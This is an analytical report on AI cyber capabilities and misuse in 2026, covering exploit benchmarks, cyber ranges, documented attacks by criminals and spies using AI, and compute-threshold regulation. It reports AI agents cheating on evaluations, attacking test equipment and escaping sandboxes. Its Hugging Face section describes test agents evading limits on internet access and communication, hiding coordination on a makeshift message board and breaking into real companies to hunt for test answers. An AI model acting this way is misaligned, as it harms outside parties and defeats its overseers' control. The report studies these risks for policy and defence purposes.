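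ExploitGym is larger and harder. OpenAI's version has 869 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux operating system's core and other programs. The model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, and must turn these into an exploit that retrieves a secret from a separate machine. There is no partial credit, and a second AI model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. Astra succeeded on 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the vulnerabilities in the original version can be exploited this way, even with standard protections turned off. If the same is true of OpenAI's version, Astra succeeded on between 61% and 71% of the exploitable vulnerabilities.

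Models sometimes cheat on these tests, so their scores can also overstate the skill being measured. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This isn't reassuring, because cheating can itself involve a real attack. After agents taking ExploitGym broke into another organisation's systems, OpenAI set traps in the hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding test equipment instead of the assigned software. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

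### Finding new flaws

Discovery is harder to test because evaluators can't easily know how many unknown flaws a program contains. Anthropic claimed a leap in both discovery and exploitation when it announced Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card, describes the model as able to find unknown vulnerabilities in open-source and closed-source programs and write working exploits for them with minimal human steering.

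Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. On several of the benchmarks, scores were also too close to the maximum to show a difference. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, the partners' version was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

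So the sceptics were probably wrong about exploitation, but they have a better case on discovery. Twenty-one organisations using Mythos Preview to check their software recorded serious vulnerabilities at about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was also offering partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

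Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a hard test because it is one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared it to elite security researchers, but Mozilla too reported no new classes of vulnerability.

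Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. These improvements save a lot of work, because a list of a thousand suspected flaws is of little use to somebody who has to check each one by hand. If the model can write an exploit for a suspected flaw, that shows the flaw is real.

OpenAI's specialists ran the most demanding published test of vulnerability discovery on Astra. They asked it to find unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser and an operating system's core, and to use them to take control. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools and web access, and could split the work among up to 64 copies of itself. The specialists supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research, which people normally do when they hunt for flaws with an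 AI agent. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The specialists then discovered that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours.

Irregular's results are less dramatic. Its FrontierCyber test uses current hardware and software with no planted flaws, and Astra met 86 of the 226 objectives, compared with 34 for Sol. It found unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. But the browser attack worked only because the test had turned off a layer of protection that users normally have. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges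 in the hardest group. (Irregular's difficulty ratings are predictions, and not very good ones, since Astra did better on the "hard" group, at 39%, than on the "medium" one, at 30%.)

The two sets of findings may be compatible, because Irregular tested without internet access and its runs may have been much shorter than the 41 hours Astra spent on the browser in OpenAI's test. The findings are still relevant to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra "Critical". One route to that rating requires working exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the specialists' tests that OpenAI describes in detail cover only one browser and one operating system. It was prudent to treat Astra as if it had met the threshold, but outsiders can't check whether its exploits cover "many" such systems, partly because OpenAI is withholding the products' names while their makers fix the flaws.

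| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit components like those that isolate OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Meet a security objective on a real product | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
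| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a long attack in several stages (average success) | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's short evasion challenges | Avoid defences | 51% | 52% |

### Attacks with many stages

A cyber range tests whether a model can keep an attack going. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The model starts with access to the network, an objective and a budget of up to 100 million tokens. AISI counts the steps the model completes and the attempts in which it reaches the end. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an organisation with industrial control equipment.

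| Model | "The Last Ones", complete takeovers | "The Last Ones", average steps | "Cooling Tower", complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |

The early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish either range. It failed on the other, "Cooling Tower", in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack such equipment. The later version finished Cooling Tower too. Both versions were the same model under the same name, so a rule that requires one test per release could miss this kind of improvement.

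Ten attempts is a small sample, so 3 successes out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and 6 out of 10 with 31% to 83%. The takeovers of "The Last Ones" therefore don't prove by themselves that the later version was better than the early one, though its success on "Cooling Tower" makes that likely. There is much stronger evidence that, within a few months, models went from never finishing these attacks to finishing them fairly often. Scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, so allowing more tokens would probably have produced more takeovers.

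Both ranges lack many of the protections a real company has. They have no staff looking for intruders and no security software to block them, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts inside the network, so it does not have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and it planned new ranges with monitoring and staff who respond during the attack.

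Over two weeks, AISI engineers also used several models to look for mistakes in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, a near-duplicate on which staff try out changes. They found and fixed several real problems. The copy was a more realistic target than a range, but the people directing the search knew the system.

Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that different companies' scores on CyScenarioBench, its test of long attacks, are comparable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark never completed a scenario. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of its attempts, Mythos Preview in 29.2%, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, in 36.7%. Astra scored 59% in September, well above all of them, assuming that Irregular had not changed the scenarios in between. It completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

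### Anthropic's later models

Since Mythos Preview, Anthropic has reported steadier gains. In its tests of skills such as exploit development, Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests, and it substantially beat Claude Opus 5 on almost all of those Anthropic reported. Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model better at discovering vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of the isolated environments it worked in.

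Most customers cannot use the model in this form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In version 5, the safeguards detected cyber requests and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. An evaluator who tested only the public version would have missed most of what the model could do on cyber tasks. An attacker with an ordinary subscription would presumably have met the same limit.

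The size of that difference depends on how the company tunes its safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests than the previous version. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before, which would mean that the old safeguards were mostly stopping harmless work.

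### Cryptography

AI also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In September 2026 engineers using AI coding agents twice broke the public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, first with 862 bits and then with 896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. The agents adapted existing software and did not invent new mathematics. In November Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in old 1,024-bit RSA, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026). One affects older protections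 for digital signatures, and the other makes it easier to factor many keys at once. Modern systems generally use keys of at least 2,048 bits, which are far harder to factor. Anthropic and OpenAI have made further findings but are restricting access to them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they describe new safeguards against the use of their models to develop attacks and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. These discoveries could matter more than any single software flaw because thousands of products may rely on the same method, but so far they have come from well-equipped laboratories and engineers, not criminals.

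### From a test score to uplift

In the notation used earlier, a score on these tests estimates only P(a, t, m), the chance of success with the model, for an unusual attacker who contributes just a goal, a budget and access to the target. Estimating the chance of success without the model requires other evidence.

Almost nobody in the RAND trial finished the harder attacks, with or without a chatbot, and those attacks were much shorter than "The Last Ones". A novice's chance of taking over that network without a model must be close to zero, so nearly the whole score is probably uplift for a novice, roughly 30 percentage points with GPT-5.5 and 60 with the later version of Mythos Preview. A specialist who could do the job in 20 hours might be no more likely to succeed with the model and would mainly save time.

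The marginal uplift is harder to estimate because it depends on the comparison model. Mythos Preview's completion rate was about 60 points higher than that of the earlier Opus 4.6, which never finished the range, and about 30 points higher than GPT-5.5's. With only ten attempts per model, chance could easily produce a 30-point gap. Neither figure measures what attackers gained in practice, because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public.

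How much these models help attackers therefore also depends on what access attackers have. OpenAI's published benchmark results for Astra come from a version for approved defenders, not the one ordinary customers get. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to bypass safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol, and the company has further safeguards outside the model. A determined attacker will try more than once, so a refusal rate for single requests probably overstates the protection. Open-weight models, which are some months behind in capability, lack even this level of protection.

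Success also depends on the target's defenses. Nobody can convert a 60% success rate on an undefended range into a rate for a bank with a security team, but Astra's stagnant evasion score suggests that the rate for the bank would be much lower. Evaluators could measure the effect of defenders by running the same attack with and without them, then repeating it with defenders who have models of their own, since those models could help them find and fix flaws before an attacker exploits them.

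Even if we knew reliably how often models succeed against defended targets, we would not know how many people will attempt such attacks. Two polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos give one early indication. They found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, but because they asked individuals, they could easily have missed a rise in attacks on companies.

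## What recorded attacks show

Since 2025, AI developers and security companies have published detailed accounts of attacks in which criminals and spies used AI models. In most of these cases, AI made familiar attacks faster or let fewer people attack more victims. By 2026, some attackers were also using it to find new vulnerabilities. Real attacks have no control group, so estimating uplift means judging what the same attacker would have done without the model.

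### Two campaigns from 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole personal data and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude collected passwords, broke into networks, chose which data to take, worked out from victims' accounts how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic judged that such an attack would otherwise have needed a team. That is plausible for 17 victims, but data extortion was common before language models, and one competent criminal could probably have extorted a few of these organisations without AI. Claude therefore helped mostly by letting the criminal attack more victims.

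Anthropic described another criminal who used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently couldn't have made the important parts work without AI, so the total uplift was large. The buyers gained much less, because they could already get ransomware from other sellers.

The more famous case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding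 and exploiting a vulnerability, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking (*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*).

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else could. Other researchers compared AI to decades-old hacking toolkits, which are useful but not transformative. Ars Technica also questioned the value of the automation when so few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic conceded that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords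 that did not work, so people had to check its results.

In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubts the 90% figure and argues that existing frameworks and scripts could have been about as efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agrees the attacks were "trivial" but thinks people who dismiss them miss the importance of a model coordinating the whole operation.

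Tentler's objection is weaker now, because models began finishing AISI's simulated network attacks by themselves the following spring. Mitrokotsa's point, that the share of the work a model does is not its uplift, is harder to answer. If a group could have broken into the same few targets by hand, using a model doesn't raise its chance of success, even if the model does 90% of the work. Anthropic wrote that the system gave the attackers a scale "typically associated with nation-state campaigns", but it also said they were working for a state. AI probably saved them a lot of staff time, but they could probably have achieved much the same result without it.

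### Individuals and small groups in 2026

The best evidence about a weak attacker comes from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. These devices guard the edge of an organisation's network. The attacker used at least two commercial models, which AWS does not name, to plan the attacks and write much of the software. The attacker got in through weak passwords, without exploiting any flaws in the devices, and then took over the central account systems of several organisations.

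AI helped this attacker a lot, but only against organisations with poor security. The attacker had left plans, notes and code on an open server, so AWS could see the many failures as well as the successes. The attacker couldn't repair a broken exploit or improvise when the model's plan didn't fit the network, and moved on whenever a target was well protected. AWS thinks an operation of this size would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team. Without AI, the attacker could probably still have guessed some of the passwords, since the technique is old, but would have struggled to get much further.

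Another campaign, between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, hit nine Mexican government agencies. The attackers used Claude Code and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026), which draws on research by the security start-up Gambit Security. They took 195 million identities and tax records, along with 15.5 million vehicle records. (Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the larger figure presumably includes duplicates, companies or the dead.)

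The attackers' identity is less clear. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an early report, describes a single unknown user who was active for about a month, while Live Science describes a small group and a campaign of two and a half months. Claude's tasks included looking for vulnerabilities, writing programs to exploit them and working out how to automate the theft, which is most of the technical work. But a skilled group might not have needed Claude. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, a hacktivist group called Guacamaya stole a huge archive of emails from Mexico's defence ministry.

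The most impressive individual attacker is a French-speaking hacktivist described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The hacktivist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers in Europe, and broke into at least 14. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, which worked on at least four websites. It also helped build a service that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious threats, but does not establish how well the hacktivist could already program. Fourteen break-ins and a working search engine would be a lot for anyone to manage alone in a few months, so it is much more certain that Claude saved the hacktivist labour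 than that it added to their skill.

### Skilled groups in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report also covers four groups with more experience or more people. The attackers in all of the report's cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models.

| Attacker | What Claude did | Result | Probably possible without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, apparently the group called Midnight Blizzard | Helped at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted; email taken from at least eight; over 300,000 identity records taken from a North African agency | Yes, with more staff and more time |
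| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion collective | Nearly all of the work in one breach | About 200 corporate customers of one software company lost data | Yes, but more slowly |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for vulnerabilities around the clock and ran parts of the intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted and a few breached; several unknown flaws found in a major security product | The intrusions probably, the research probably not at that pace |
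| Russian-speaking extortionists | Ran many attacks in parallel | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days; account keys stolen from at least one; no access to the unreleased Claude model they wanted | Single attacks yes, the pace probably not |

The US government blames Midnight Blizzard's parent agency, Russia's foreign intelligence service, for the 2020 SolarWinds breach, so the group had little need of AI to break into ministries. But AI did make it faster. When a security product detected one of its malicious programs, AI agents modified the program until the product no longer recognised it. The best models were weakest at evasion in Irregular's tests, but this case suggests that a skilled group can partly make up for that by building a good process around a weaker model. Anthropic claims only that such attackers can outrun new detections "at least in theory".

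Speed also helped the extortionists. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a security team that checked its alerts the next morning would have been too late to prevent it.

The undergraduates' group is the best sign that AI is also helping attackers with difficult work. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique, because newly found vulnerabilities are usually of a familiar type.

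In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that, for the first time, the company had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A criminal group had planned to use the exploit in a mass attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls this the first "confirmed" case, a stronger claim than Google's "we believe". Google says its discovery may have prevented the attack, and SiliconANGLE adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with it, so the group seems to have gained little from the exploit. The software's maker has since fixed the flaw. Criminals could already buy zero-days, but good ones are expensive, so a model that finds them cheaply would give real uplift even to a well-funded group.

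### What ordinary misuse looks like

Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are its most notable and not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of these users had Claude help them develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 of them (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which is a large part of what the agents in the notable cases did.

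Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. They take the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated things, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. The rating is also a poor measure of harm. It adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact, so somebody who writes working malware and never uses it can still score highly. Guru and colleagues say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

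### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The most serious AI break-in of 2026 had no human attacker. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in during an internal test.

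The test was ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards to see how much the models could do. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the agents were not supposed to have internet access or communicate with agents working on different tasks. They got around both restrictions and improvised a message board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents went looking for the answers elsewhere.

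Between July 10 and 12, OpenAI models found Hugging Face credentials exposed online, exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and gained administrator-level access to several of its clusters. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. An internal research model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this. Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

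The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the text they were supposed to retrieve, but they believed the grading software would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

No human seems to have intended to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff told the models to exploit software, but only the software in the test, and the company describes the dangerous actions as ones "that no human directed". *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. That makes the incident a loss of control rather than misuse, if misuse means a person deliberately using a model to cause harm. It is unclear under the 2021 definition whether a break-in that nobody intended counts as malicious cyber-enabled activity.

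OpenAI also seems to have been careless. One of its teams noticed some of the agents' forbidden communication and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. One agent noted in its written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead.

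The incident shows what the models could do against a real company whose source code they did not have, which the tests on simulated networks could not show. It isn't direct evidence of uplift, because there was no attacker to help. Someone who deliberately aimed the same agents at Hugging Face might have done more damage, since these agents interfered with each other and were mostly looking for test answers. But few attackers could afford as much inference compute as these agents used.

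Hugging Face's defences also worked reasonably well. An AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged the intrusion, and the company contained it before hearing from OpenAI. Staff first tried using commercial models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safeguards blocked this work because it involved real attack commands, whereas the attacking agents had been running with reduced safeguards. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

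### Influence campaigns with little or no hacking

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, October 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. They also ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who did not know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

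The two campaigns involved little or no hacking. The Russian operators forged a leak, whereas obtaining a real one might have required a break-in. Even so, the proposed cloud rule's list of malicious cyber uses included generating disinformation, so read literally it would cover the model's role in both campaigns. A tally of AI-enabled cyber activity based on that list would therefore count the use of fake journalists together with the attack on the 600 FortiGate devices.

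The uplift was probably modest too. People had to run the research centre and get the articles published, and they could have hired writers and forgers, at greater expense, to do what ChatGPT did. Anthropic found much the same in a network of about 70 fake news sites that it traced to a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and hardly anybody seems to have read them. In Anthropic's report, the operations that reached the most real people had state media to distribute their material. AI makes propaganda much cheaper to write, but finding an audience was harder than writing the material.

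### More known flaws, and more exploited ones

Individual cases can't show whether attacks are becoming more common overall. One possible indicator is the number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities, which passed 100,000 for 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

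A steady share sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws is the share multiplied by the total:

100,000 × 1.4% = 1,400

The 2025 total must have been under about 50,000, so at most 700 flaws were exploited that year if the share was the same. Attackers therefore exploited roughly twice as many different flaws in 2026, with six weeks of the year left. The share should have fallen if AI had mostly been finding trivial flaws that no attacker wants, but it didn't. This suggests that attackers kept up with the larger supply, although better detection of attacks would have the same effect on the figures.

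Neither number measures uplift. Many of the recorded flaws had been in the software for years, and attackers are worse off once a defender finds and fixes one. The exploited flaws include some that attackers used without AI. Flaw counts are also a poor guide to the number of victims, since criminals might use one flaw against a single company and another against ten thousand. The FortiGate campaign's 600 break-ins would add nothing to the count, because the attacker got in with weak passwords.

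What happens after a flaw is discovered matters at least as much as the discovery. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Few software makers have Microsoft's resources. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4% had a fix, though the true rate may be higher because a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger.

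The backlog of unfixed flaws becomes more dangerous as attackers get models that can find the same flaws. Judging by how far open-weight models lag, maintainers have roughly half a year to fix a flaw before anyone can download a model about as good as the one that found it. Even when maintainers fix a flaw quickly, the fix protects only those who install it, and Anthropic says opportunistic criminals habitually race to exploit newly fixed flaws.

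In June 2026, the intelligence-sharing Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned about AI and cyberattacks. Their agencies can see classified incidents that companies can't, so their judgement deserves some weight. But governments issue warnings so that people prepare, ideally before the worst attacks happen, so the warning is weak evidence of how much AI has already helped attackers.

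### Which attacks get reported

Published cases come disproportionately from companies that can monitor how their own models are used. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only the use of Claude. Nobody can monitor open-weight models in the same way when they run on an attacker's own machines, so their misuse is almost certainly underreported. Even with a complete log of the attack on its systems, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the model behind it was open-weight or commercial.

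Investigators who start from the victim's side can catch some of what AI developers miss. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on incident response by Google's Mandiant as well as on activity seen in Gemini. But these investigators may not be able to tell that an attacker used AI unless the attacker is as careless as the one AWS found. Recorded attacks therefore probably underrepresent careful attackers, who are likely to be more capable.

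Other biases make AI look more important than it is. Companies publish their most striking cases, and a developer that also sells its models for defence has some interest in making attacks with AI sound formidable. Developers often can't see what happens once an operation leaves their platform, so they know more about what an attacker asked for than what the attacker achieved.

These gaps are widest for the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos up to August 2026. It credits safeguards that greatly limit harmful cyber work, and Mythos's small number of approved users must also help. But Anthropic can only count what it detects, and some attackers use stolen accounts, where their requests are mixed with the legitimate owner's.

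## Whether the threshold separates dangerous models from the rest

In every hacking case in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. That December, the company disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many of the attackers therefore probably used models that a rule based on the compute threshold would not have covered.

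A threshold of this kind is a test, and it can go wrong by missing a model that gives attackers a lot of help or by catching one that gives them hardly any. As rates, these errors are:

miss rate = capable models below the threshold ÷ all capable models

false-alarm rate = harmless models above the threshold ÷ all harmless models

A useful threshold has to keep the rates of both misses and false alarms fairly low. Regulators could eliminate misses by setting the threshold low enough to cover every model, or eliminate false alarms by setting it high enough to cover none. The two errors also have different consequences, since a false alarm makes a rich company do some paperwork, while a miss may mean that nobody outside the developer examines the model.

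Both rates depend on what "capable" means. Under a low standard, a model only has to carry out a complete simple attack for a user who knows nothing about security, as the agents in RAND's follow-up test did. Under a high standard, it has to take over a whole simulated company network by itself, which no model did in AISI's tests before Mythos Preview.

### The December 2026 disclosures

Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Both said so on December 4, Kaplan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and McCandlish on X, where he added that outsiders tend to overestimate Anthropic's training compute. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that developers slow down at agreed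 levels of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). Kaplan also published Anthropic's own losses.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account on a Chinese technology site. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since much of it is used for work that isn't counted in any single model's total.

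*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish confirmed on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's count includes it too, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 are presumably not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because a single model above the threshold is enough.

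Anthropic does not seem to have said whether Mythos and Fable are below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" leaves room for both to be above it, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably is too. Anthropic released at least eleven Claude models in 2026, counting each version sold as both Fable and Mythos once. If Mythos Preview and the three versions of Fable were all above the threshold, the other seven would still be "most".

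The models below the threshold can't all be small and cheap, because some of them advanced the frontier. Opus 5.5 is the most important uncertain case. It scored 177.4 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks, while Fable 5.1, released a month earlier, scored 174.6. If Nesov is wrong and training Opus 5.5 took fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold missed a model that was better overall than Fable 5.1.

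The disclosure also covers only released models. By November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3, well above the 179.4 of Fable 5.2, its best released model. The internal model's training compute is unknown.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. He seems to have taken this from a review by California, probably the one behind the Governor of California's November 18 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI used fewer than 10^26 operations to train the models that broke into Hugging Face. This would be the clearest recorded case of dangerous models falling below the threshold, since those models exploited unknown flaws in a real company's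 systems.

However, McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures. The incident might also have fallen outside California's law for a different reason, because most of the incidents developers must report under it involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

### What is known about individual models

Developers generally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, so most published figures are outside estimates. One way to estimate training compute is from the hardware available. *My picture of the present in AI* uses this method and gives roughly 10^27 operations as a reasonable estimate for Mythos. It assumes that a leading company could use about 200,000 H100 chips for a training run in late 2025. Together, these chips perform 4×10^20 operations per second at their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Three months at 40% utilisation gives about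 1.3×10^27 operations.

Another method estimates a model's size from its price. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos costs about five times more to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Price is weak evidence of size, because a company can charge more for a better model even if it isn't larger.

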